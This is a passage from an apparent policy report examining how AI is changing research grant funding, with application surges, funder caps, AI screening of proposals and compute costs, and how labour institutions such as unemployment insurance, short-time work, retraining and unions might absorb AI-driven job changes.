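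| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance of winning funding | No detectable difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications in the first year or two | No detectable difference | About 5% more |

The extra NIH publications were mostly not among the most highly cited papers.

The later proposals were probably less distinctive because the projects themselves had moved closer to recent winners, rather than because of AI's bland style. When Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with AI rewrites of them, the originals and rewrites were almost equally distinctive. But they do not claim that AI caused the shift in projects. Researchers might, for example, write bold proposals by hand and use AI for routine ones. The study also covers only abstracts, and its data end in 2025, before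 agents that can write a whole application were common.

Four percentage points is a large advantage at the NIH. If one application in five normally succeeds, it raises an applicant's chances by a fifth. But the number of grants does not grow when more people use AI, so once all applicants use it, their chances return to what they were, and their ideas are more similar. Yifan Qian draws this contrast between the benefit to individual applicants and the convergence of their ideas as a group in Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*.

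### Six applications a year

The NIH was one of the first large funders to limit applications because of AI. In July 2025, it announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher. Some people had used AI to submit more than 40 in a single round, according to the notice quoted in 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions*.

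The cap is clear and easy to enforce, and it deals with the extreme cases, but it will do little about a general surge. The NIH said relatively few researchers submitted more than six applications a year, and someone who used to submit two can triple that and stay within the limit. The cap also doesn't limit how many people apply. The ERC's 2027 rules, summarised in the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, normally allow each applicant only one proposal, yet ERC Starting Grant applications still rose by 60%.

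The same NIH notice ruled out applications "substantially developed by AI". An applicant who breaks this rule can lose a grant that has already been awarded. Rees and Wilsdon think such bans are impossible to enforce, because AI detectors accuse many innocent people. The NIH allows limited help from AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), so an honest applicant also has to guess how much help counts as "substantially developed". The NSF's approach seems better. It encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for whatever they submit.

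Some British funders limit resubmissions instead. Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* covers one such policy, which critics said would create "single points of failure" in research careers. They have a strong case. In one round of standard grants for social science, only 9% of bids won funding. When success rates are that low and reviewers disagree, one rejection is weak evidence about the quality of an idea. A funder could allow one resubmission after a year's wait, which would spread out the work and still give unlucky applicants a second chance.

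### UKRI's eight measures

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, has the broadest plan. It aims to at least halve grant processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for projects that researchers propose themselves (Times Higher Education, *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, 2026). In September, UKRI (2026) announced eight measures, all of which have drawbacks, and it began introducing them in October.

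| Measure | How it could help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on applications to popular calls | Reduces the number before review starts | Universities have to choose who applies |
| Larger and longer awards for government priorities | Fewer competitions to run | More depends on each decision |
| More freedom for programme directors over how to assess | Small awards can get a lighter process | Applicants face a different process each time |
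| In-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards | Tests whether applicants understand their own plans | Slow, and favours confident speakers |
| More distributed peer review | Every application brings its own reviewers | Applicants may judge their rivals |
| First sift by UKRI staff | Removes weak proposals quickly | Staff may not know the field |
| Weighted scores for several criteria | Makes the trade-offs explicit | Small differences in scores look meaningful |
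| Trials of AI-assisted assessment | Cheap and fast | May copy the biases of past decisions |

Limits on applications shift some of the work of choosing projects to universities. One recent UKRI scheme accepted only one lead application from each institution, so each university had to run its own competition first. Salmon cites a review for UKRI that found anecdotal evidence of poor choices at that stage, because some institutions have little experience of selecting projects.

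The science minister, Chris McDonald, favoured larger awards and has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity". One competition for a £5 million award takes less reviewing than ten for £500,000 each. But small grants let a funder try many ideas, and Hetan Shah of the British Academy has argued that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better".

Distributed peer review is the most promising of the eight measures in the table for handling a surge in applications, because it is the only one that increases a funder's review capacity as fast as its workload. Everyone who applies must also review some of the other applications. If each applicant reviews eight, every proposal gets eight reviews, whether 100 people apply or 10,000. This also makes applying more work, since even someone who submits a careless proposal must spend several days reading others.

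The system gives applicants a reason to mark down their rivals, though a funder can prevent most of this by splitting applicants into groups and having each group review another. The reviewing is also harder for some applicants than others. UKRI (2026) acknowledges this for early-career and part-time researchers in its guidelines for a funding call that uses the method, and lets other members of their teams do the reviewing. A more serious threat is that applicants will hand the reviewing to AI, which would remove the work that reviewing adds to each application and bring on the convergence that Rees and Wilsdon fear. Funders could discourage this by asking a sample of reviewers to defend their scores on a short call.

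### The call in which AI rejected half

UKRI plans to start AI-assisted assessment carefully, by comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. About two weeks after this announcement, news broke that a network UKRI funds had already gone much further.

The network, CRANE, supports cybersecurity research. Its summer call offered about £580,000 in awards of up to £50,000, according to CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. Applications closed on 31 July, and a panel was to rank them in early September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person read them. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported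 that CRANE had agreed to review all of them again after a backlash from academics. The second review took up whatever time the tool had saved, and projects due to start between October and December had to wait for it.

A test on real UKRI applications gives some idea of how many good proposals such a tool might reject. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran six openly available models on 2,267 proposals from 2023 in social science, engineering and physical science. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they averaged up to ten scores per proposal from each model. They then measured the correlation between the resulting rankings and those of the original reviewers, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

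| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Best model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Best model and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Best model and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

The best model was only a little worse than a human reviewer at predicting what another reviewer would think, mainly because reviewers agree so little. It was much worse than a panel member at predicting what another panel member would think, though panel members had seen the reviewers' comments, which probably made them agree more. Given two proposals, the model would pick the one that reviewers preferred between 57% and 61% of the time, similar to the 60% that the best model scored on AI safety proposals in the TASTE test.

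The models were fairly small because UKRI allowed the team to use only software that ran inside its secure system. The models also received only two sections of each application. Stronger models given the full text might do better, though newer models did not improve on TASTE.

A correlation of 0.26 is high enough to screen out the very weakest proposals but far too low to reject half of all proposals. The next table shows how many of the top 5% of proposals, by reviewers' average score, a funder would lose by screening with the model. It assumes that the model's scores and the reviewers' both follow a bell curve.

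| Share of all proposals that AI rejects | Share of the top 5% lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 3% |
| 17% | About 6% |
| 50% | About 28% |

Rejecting half the proposals at random would lose 50% of the best ones, so the model does better than chance. But few applicants would accept a process that rejects more than a quarter of the best proposals unread. CRANE's tool may have performed better or worse than this model.

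The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI more sensibly. Its system flags biomedical proposals it rates as unlikely to succeed, and two people who know the field then read each flagged proposal. This year the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals (17%), and the readers overruled it on 46 of them, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Since the readers overruled more than a third of its rejections, no funder should let such a system reject proposals alone.

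But the safeguard uses up much of the saving. The foundation avoided sending 76 proposals, about 11% of the total, to specialist reviewers, but this took 244 shorter readings. It also doesn't know whether any of the 76 deserved a grant, though it could find out by sending a random ten of them to specialists each year without revealing that the AI had flagged them. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, a paper about the foundation's pilot, warns that software that closely matches past reviewers may simply have learned their prejudices, such as marking down people who write in a second language.

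Thelwall and colleagues suggest modest roles for AI, such as replacing one of several reviewers or flagging proposals that all the reviewers may have misjudged. They would consider letting AI decide alone in exceptional cases, including grants so small that expert review costs too much relative to the award. CRANE's £10,000 awards might have qualified. Even then, a funder should tell applicants beforehand and let them ask for a human reader.

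### Lotteries and track records

If reviewers can't tell the best proposals apart, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers choose a group of strong proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from that group. Some funders already do this, and Research POP describes it as one option for the ERC.

A lottery is a quick and fair way to choose between proposals when reviewers would mostly be guessing. It also protects unusual ideas, which tend to split reviewers and so lose to proposals that everyone finds quite good. But reviewers still have to read every proposal to decide which ones enter the draw, and the bar for entry has to be high. About 95% of proposals now pass the threshold for the Marie Curie fellowships, and a similar threshold at the ERC would put some 7,300 of its 7,710 applicants in the draw. A better design for 373 grants might give 100 to the proposals that reviewers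 clearly agree should be funded, and draw the other 273 from the next 800 or so. A lottery also encourages people to submit more proposals, since each one is another chance to win, so it needs a strict limit per person.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to focus less on proposals and more on what researchers and their teams have already done, with AI helping to build a profile of each candidate. Their reason is that an AI agent can write a good plan but cannot invent a career of good work. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) similarly argues for judging finished work instead of proposals, because predicting which project will succeed is much harder than assessing one that has.

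Track records are harder to fake than plans, but AI can inflate them too. According to the same article, formulaic papers churned out from public data are passing peer review at high-ranking journals. Judging people by their records also favours researchers who have already had funding. Somebody fresh from a PhD has little to show. Rees and Wilsdon recognise this problem, and warn against concentrating resources on the already successful. A funder that adopts their idea should hold a separate competition for newcomers, perhaps with a two-page plan and an interview.

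Funders can even do without applications, which prevents them from being flooded with them. Imperial College London developed an AI tool that searches for climate research close to commercial use. In March, it led to an offer of £35,000 to Joanna Sadler, an Edinburgh chemist who had never applied, according to *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*. But a search like this can only find work that is already visible, so it suits the last steps towards a product better than new ideas.

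To counter convergence, funders need to offer money that ordinary competitions do not. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI-driven news. One studies a widely used English-language system and has data and early results. The other studies a language with few speakers, for which nobody has built a dataset. Reviewers can reasonably judge the first more feasible every time, so the second language stays neglected because it was neglected before. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support worthwhile questions before researchers can write competitive applications about them. Small grants for building a dataset or a method would also help correct for AI's apparent pull towards whatever won last year, because they would make new topics ready to compete.

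### A researcher's AI bill and a grant

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $530,000 over a year of 220 working days.

An ERC Starting Grant, one of Europe's most prestigious grants, provides up to €1.5 million over five years, plus extra for some costs. The 421 grants awarded in 2026 total €705 million, or about €335,000 a year each. Even at $1.20 to the euro, that is about $400,000. According to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026), the winners expect to create more than 2,700 jobs, or about six per grant. One OpenAI researcher's AI use therefore costs about a third more a year than a grant that pays for a whole team. CRANE's largest award, £50,000, would cover that researcher's AI use for about 28 working days.

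Most academics need far less than $2,400 of AI a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and its researchers work in the field where AI agents are most useful. A historian or a field biologist might do very well with a few dollars of AI a day. But a tenth of OpenAI's level would still cost about $53,000 a year, roughly the amount of ERC funding for each job on a team. Many research groups will soon have to choose between another junior researcher and a lot of AI. Some should choose the researcher, because today's junior researchers will be checking AI's work in ten years.

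Fixed budgets make the choice harder. A researcher who applied to the ERC this October may still be spending the money in 2032, and nobody knows what AI will cost or be able to do by then. OpenAI's median figure roughly quadrupled between the late summer and October. Funders could let grant-holders move money between staff, equipment and AI without asking permission, and review the balance each year. This would cost almost nothing and would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

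### Public computers

Governments already give researchers computing power, but on a much smaller scale than the labs do. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has piloted the National AI Research Resource, which offers computing, data and models from government agencies and companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. At OpenAI's median rate, that would pay for the AI use of about 820 researchers.

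The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips. The government plans to expand the resource at least twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8 times a year. The compute used at the frontier has been tripling each year, so academics would fall further behind even if the plan succeeded. The UK has also given £60 million to labs at Oxford and UCL. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes this as a more grassroots approach by a country that knows it cannot outspend the technology companies. The £60 million would pay for about 150 years of AI use by one median OpenAI researcher.

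The EU is setting up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for a few much larger "gigafactories". Researchers will share these facilities with companies, so the rules on who gets computing time will matter as much as the number of chips.

Public supercomputers also solve only part of the problem, because they run models that anyone can download, while the strongest models are available only from the companies that made them. Public machines are the right choice for confidential data, as in Thelwall's test, and for work that others must be able to repeat exactly. For other work, funders could buy access to the companies' models for all their grant-holders together. A national funder can negotiate a lower price and the right to switch supplier, which a single laboratory cannot do.

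### Laboratories and checking

By the bottleneck formula, a faster laboratory can be worth more than better AI. Suppose that reading, analysis and writing take 30% of a project, laboratory work 50%, and checking the results 20%. AI that does the first part ten times faster makes the whole project 1.37 times as fast. AI that does it twenty times faster raises the project's speed only to 1.40 times the original. Doubling the speed of the laboratory work instead raises it to 2.1 times. For this project, a funder should spend its next pound on equipment and technicians.

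Two American programmes follow this logic. In 2025, the NSF offered up to $100 million for "programmable cloud laboratories", where researchers can order experiments remotely and machines carry out much of the work. In November that year, the president ordered the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories under a programme called the Genesis Mission. The UK puts more emphasis on combining skills. A current UKRI call, *Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering*, funds exploratory projects that bring together people who know AI and people who know a scientific field.

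Automated laboratories work best for short, repeatable experiments, such as testing thousands of possible battery materials. They can't shorten a five-year study of ageing, so faster machines in one discipline will not make up for a shortage of patients or field sites in another.

Faster experiments also produce more results to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validation the new bottleneck in science, now that AI agents can take over tasks such as running analyses and writing grant proposals. Funders should have expected this from genome sequencing, where interpreting data became the slow step once producing it became cheap. But academic careers still reward new findings far more than careful checks of old ones, so checking will stay understaffed unless someone pays for it directly.

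A few programmes pay for checking and maintenance. An NIH initiative pays independent laboratories to repeat important biomedical studies. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the upkeep of widely used open-source software and has supported work on curl, whose maintainers now handle many AI-generated reports. The budgets of these programmes are tiny compared with those for new research.

Funders could afford to check much more research than they do now, because they only need to check a sample. If a funder picked one project in ten and spent half the project's original cost on repeating its main result, the checks would cost 5% of its budget. Some of the checks should go to results that other researchers are about to build on, since a mistake there wastes the most money. The rest should be random, so that every grant-holder knows their work might be checked.

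## Can labour institutions absorb a sudden change in who does the work?

Labour institutions could probably cope with a steady rise in layoffs from AI, though many American workers would run out of benefits too soon. They are much less equipped to help when employers hire fewer young people, which seems to have happened first, because unemployment insurance, short-time work and notice rules all protect people who already have a job.

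### A 19% gap among the young

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

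Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, so the shortfall is 19%. This much-quoted figure is therefore a gap between two groups of young workers, and only about half of it is an actual fall in employment.

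Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But the gap among young workers is widening, and was 15% in July 2025.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed.

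Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they list three reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, so part of it may reflect weaker demand for graduates in general. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, perhaps because ADP's sample contains few small firms and many AI-exposed jobs.

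The usual rival explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022 and technology firms stopped hiring. That fits the start of the gap well, since few employers had changed how they worked by early 2023. It does not explain why the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, or why the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs. AI probably explains a growing part of the 19%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

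### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

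Yet total employment is about the same at firms that use AI heavily as at other firms, because fewer people are leaving as well. That makes the French result harder to interpret. When fewer employees quit, employers have fewer jobs to fill, which affects young people most because they are the ones looking for work. Economic uncertainty could produce the same pattern without AI, although it would not obviously affect occupations exposed to AI more than others.

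Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In the American payroll data, by contrast, young people in less exposed jobs did well. The results may differ because Canada's job market is weak for everyone under 25, which could hide a small effect of AI.

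Surveys of employers also leave it unclear whether AI will raise or lower employment. The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, in a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. But in another of the bank's surveys, of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, so the first result does not show that AI creates jobs.

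### How late would official statistics be?

The American government publishes several measures of employment, and the fastest ones contain the least detail.

| US source | Usual delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit claims | 5 days | People who apply for unemployment benefit |
| Monthly jobs report | 3 weeks after the survey week | Employment by industry; unemployment by age |
| Job openings and turnover | 5 weeks after the month ends | Hires, resignations and layoffs by industry |
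| Payroll tax records | 5 months after the quarter ends | Nearly all jobs, by industry and county |
| Occupation survey | About a year, averaged over three years | Jobs and pay in each occupation |

Unemployment claims would show within a week or two if a million office workers lost their jobs, but would show almost nothing if firms hired a million fewer graduates, because most new graduates cannot claim. The unemployment rate for young people would rise within a few months, but economists would have to wait more than a year for the occupation survey to see which jobs had disappeared.

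A survey can also be too small to show the change. Suppose a monthly survey reaches 2,000 young people in exposed jobs. From chance alone, its estimate of how many young people hold such jobs would have a margin of error of about 4%, and a comparison between two months would have a margin of about 6%. The gap in the ADP data grew by four percentage points in eleven months, so this survey could miss a year of that growth. Averaging several months reduces the noise but adds to the delay.

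Payroll data avoid most of these problems. The Stanford team published its June figures by age and occupation on 12 August, about six weeks after the month ended. But governments should not have to depend on data from one company's customers, and that company, ADP, lacks job titles for about 30% of the sample. Employers in Britain and France already send the authorities details of each employee's pay, usually every month. The British returns do not include occupation. Adding it would inconvenience employers for a year or so, but would then give the government a nearly complete count of who is being hired for which jobs.

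### Asking employers about AI

Lawmakers have mostly proposed instead that employers report layoffs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. Hardly any said yes in the first few months. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had dismissed and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI.

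The question about vacancies is the useful one, given where the gap has appeared. But to answer either question, employers must give a motive, which they have reasons to misstate. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes. Counts of hires and departures by age and occupation would be harder to slant, and researchers could use them to look for AI's effect themselves.

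Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, would instead require employers to disclose their use of AI to their own staff. That would do little to improve national statistics, but workers could learn of a change before it affected their jobs.

### Who still gets hired at the labs?

When AI multiplies workers' output, the effects on staff should appear first at frontier labs. At Anthropic, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If demand for engineers had fallen in proportion, the company would need very few.

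The few public statements about staffing suggest different trends. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it would triple its workforce outside the United States. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to slow its hiring because it expected to do much more with fewer people. That plan still implies growth, and neither statement distinguishes researchers from other staff, or new graduates from experienced workers.

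The labs are also a poor guide to other employers because their sales are growing so fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $30 billion by this spring (Powell, 2026, *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*). A company growing that fast could need far fewer people per dollar of sales and still hire everyone it could find. An insurer with the same productivity gain but sales growing by 3% a year would have to cut staff or produce more than it could sell.

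Fist and colleagues want labs to disclose changes in research staff, among other figures. A breakdown by age and role would be more useful than the total, because it would show whether a lab that automates its research still trains beginners.

### Thirty-one times the usual claims

In spring 2020, new claims for unemployment benefit in the United States jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record, set in 1982, was 695,000. Nearly every state's computers crashed, and staff worked from early morning until late at night, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

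An office that could process 30% more claims than usual would need about 100 weeks to clear that single week's claims, even if new claims returned to normal the next week.

Congress also added three programmes at once, to cover people the normal rules excluded, to extend benefits for more weeks and to increase them. States had to program each one into systems that were already failing. The Labor Department's inspector general found that, after the law passed, states took an average of 38 days to make a first payment to the newly eligible and 50 days to make a first payment for the extra weeks. By May, international crime rings were flooding the new programmes with fake claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud.

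Rules written in a hurry caused trouble for months. Several states had asked claimants only once whether COVID-19 was the reason they were out of work. In the autumn, the Labor Department told states that they needed a reason for every week. Those that had asked only once had to go back to everyone they had paid, and anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid. Another programme, which President Trump announced on 8 August, ran out of money on 5 September, when fewer than half the states had it working.

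Evermore still considers the programmes a great success, with good reason. They paid $850 billion to 53 million people, about $16,000 each, and helped the economy recover quickly. Even payments that arrived six weeks late were much better than none. But Congress halved the funding to repair the system in 2023, and the Trump administration took back money that states had already received.

### A slower shock that lasts longer

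AI is unlikely to put 6.6 million people out of work in a week. In 2020, governments ordered businesses to close at the same time, but firms adopt AI at different times. If AI cost five million Americans their jobs in a single year, it would be a disaster, but it would add only about 96,000 unemployment claims a week. That would raise the weekly total by 46%, to about 307,000, which is less than half the 1982 record. State offices would be strained but would probably keep paying benefits.

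The greater danger is that unemployment benefits would run out. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, Massachusetts for up to 30, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina for no more than 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. People with similar skills might all be looking for work at once, so their searches would take longer than usual. Many people who lose their jobs in a normal recession can wait for their old industry to recover, but jobs lost to automation might never return.

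The federal Extended Benefits programme is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but it has rarely helped much because its trigger is hard to meet. Under the standard rule, the share of insured workers drawing benefits must reach 5% and be at least 20% above its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

If AI doubles that share in some state from 3% to 6% and it stays there, the extra weeks start in the first year, because 6% is twice the earlier average. In the second year, the average has risen to 4.5%, and 6% is still high enough above it for the extra weeks to continue. In the third, the average is 6%, so they stop even though no more people have found work. The rule suits a recession, which ends, but fails when the change is permanent. It also counts only people who are drawing benefits, so a state that cuts them off after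 12 weeks looks healthier than it is.

Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times. A better trigger would use the total unemployment rate and drop the comparison with earlier years. Congress could make both changes without mentioning AI.

Low take-up of unemployment benefits is a further problem. According to Equitable Growth, government statisticians found in 2022 that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied. Many thought they were not eligible, and others gave up on the forms.

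### Short-time work

Germany's best-known response to a slump is *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work. A firm that needs a fifth less labour can cut everyone's hours by a fifth instead of dismissing workers. The state employment agency replaces 60% of the net pay each worker loses, or 67% for parents. A childless worker whose hours fall by a fifth keeps about 92% of the usual take-home pay. At the peak in April 2020, around six million people were on the scheme.

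Short-time work takes effect quickly because the employer applies for a whole workforce at once, and nobody has to look for a new job. Few employers use the US version, usually called work sharing. Evermore thinks it could have kept many more people in their jobs in 2020 if employers had known about it.

The German scheme is a poor fit for automation, though, because the law requires the loss of work to be temporary. That condition makes economic sense. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme preserved jobs after the 2008 financial crisis while the subsidy lasted, but did little for workers in the long run when their firm's troubles persisted. It also kept people at weak firms when stronger ones could have hired them.

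Since April 2024, Germany has had a scheme better suited to AI. If structural change threatens the jobs of at least a fifth of a firm's staff, or a tenth at smaller firms, the agency will replace the same share of lost pay while those workers retrain for other work with the same employer. The employer must pay for the course, which has to last more than 120 hours, and must have an agreement with a union or works council. The scheme reaches people before they lose their jobs, but only where the employer expects to have other work for them.

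### Does retraining work?

The longest test of retraining is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that began in 1962. It offered income support and free training to people who had lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reviews six decades of evidence.

Two of the best-known evaluations disagree. One, published by the research company Mathematica in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. After four years, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income while training that the programme's costs to society exceeded its benefits by $53,802 per participant. The study covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work, and ended just as any benefits might have begun to show.

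The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison, between groups of workers whose petitions for help went to different government investigators, some of whom approved far more petitions than others. Workers who happened to get a lenient investigator were otherwise much like those who got a strict one, so differences in their later earnings probably came from the programme. Hyman found that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 during training. The gains faded in states where training was short.

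Hyman's result is more convincing, but it describes workers who needed skills that employers wanted at the time. A two-year course is riskier now. AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over those two years at METR's latest doubling time, or about elevenfold if they doubled every seven months. Nobody can say with confidence which office skills will still be scarce by then. Short courses tied to an actual vacancy carry less of this risk, though their gains may also fade.

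Even a good programme can miss many of the people it is meant to help. In its first six years, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme approved none of the 26 applications it received. Later applicants often waited months or years because officials first had to establish that imports had caused the job losses. Competition from China eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. It closed to new applicants in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it.

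A programme for AI job losses would face a harder version of that problem. Officials could count imported shoes, but they would find it very difficult to prove that a bank closed a department because of AI rather than high costs or a merger. Equitable Growth recommends making most help available to anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, with extra support for the worst-affected groups.

Wage insurance, one part of the trade programme, tops up the pay of people who take a new job at a lower wage. It was open to workers over 50 and paid up to $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below the age limit, and found that the insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The extra tax revenue and lower benefit spending covered its cost. With wage insurance, a programmer who moved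 to a worse-paid job would get help at once and could learn the new work by doing it.

### Sixty days' notice

American law requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In most cases, a layoff counts only if it removes at least 50 people and at least a third of the staff at one site. The rule may not apply to a firm that dismisses 20 people every few months, and it doesn't cover hiring freezes.

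Notice is still valuable because it gives states time to prepare help before workers lose their jobs. If a state treated each notice as an application for benefits and training on behalf of everyone named in it, help could be ready on the first day of unemployment. Equitable Growth proposes something similar, with automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations and rewards for firms that warn workers sooner.

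### Graduates and freelancers

These instruments share a blind spot.

| Who needs help | Unemployment insurance | Short-time work | Notice of layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee dismissed with 200 colleagues | Yes | Only if the firm keeps the jobs | Yes |
| Employee whom a small firm dismisses | Yes | Only if the firm keeps the job | No |
| Freelance translator whose clients switch to AI | Usually no | No | No |
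| Graduate whom nobody hires | Usually no | No | No |

American unemployment insurance excludes freelancers because employers' payroll taxes fund it, and a freelancer has no employer. Congress covered them temporarily in 2020, which shows that covering them is possible but that checking their income from scratch in an emergency invites fraud. A permanent scheme would collect contributions and income records in advance. IPPR suggests "portable benefits" that stay with workers as they move between jobs.

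Graduates miss out on unemployment benefit because they have not earned enough to qualify. This matters more than it used to, since most of the gap in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data comes from young people not being hired. A bad start to a career can also lower their pay for years. One solution is Denmark's, where new graduates can draw the benefit at a reduced rate, normally for up to a year, if they join an insurance fund within two weeks of finishing their course.

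However, money does not replace the experience of a first job. A subsidy for employers who hire beginners would address the loss of experience more directly. Some of it would go to firms that would have hired beginners anyway, so a government should try it in a few regions first and compare them with the rest.

### What unions have won

Unions have mostly won notice, consent and some control over how employers use AI, not guarantees of employment. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or counting its text as a writer's work. At the news site Politico, the staff's contract required human oversight and 60 days' notice of new technology affecting their jobs. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by introducing two AI tools. Game workers at Microsoft's ZeniMax won a contract in 2025 that lets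 their union bargain over AI that affects their work.

These clauses can be enforced within months, faster than most new laws. They also give people who know the work, and can tell which tasks a tool does badly, a say in the decision. But they cover only existing staff. A union whose members fear for their own jobs might even accept fewer recruits in return for a promise of no dismissals.

German law requires employers to consult works councils, which employees elect, when planning to use AI. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense. When a firm makes a major change, the council can usually insist on compensation for those who lose out, but it cannot forbid the change. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled that a council had no veto over staff using ChatGPT through their own private accounts.

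Few of the people closest to the acceleration have such protection. About 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and even fewer do in software. About half of German employees work under a collective agreement, but the share is much lower in information technology. Around 300 Google DeepMind staff in London reportedly sought to join a union in 2025, mainly because of the company's military contracts.

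Software and research staff have had little reason to organise while their pay was high and jobs were plentiful. That may change, but if they wait until AI can do most of their work, they will have much less bargaining power because employers will be able to replace them more easily. IPPR wants the law to require employers to consult staff about AI whether or not they have a union, which would at least cover people in the meantime.

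### Preparing as for a pandemic

Governments cannot easily spend billions preparing for mass unemployment before it happens, but if they wait until it does, they may be too late. Powell, a researcher at IPPR, calls this a "timing trap". IPPR's scenarios for Britain range from no job losses to eight million.

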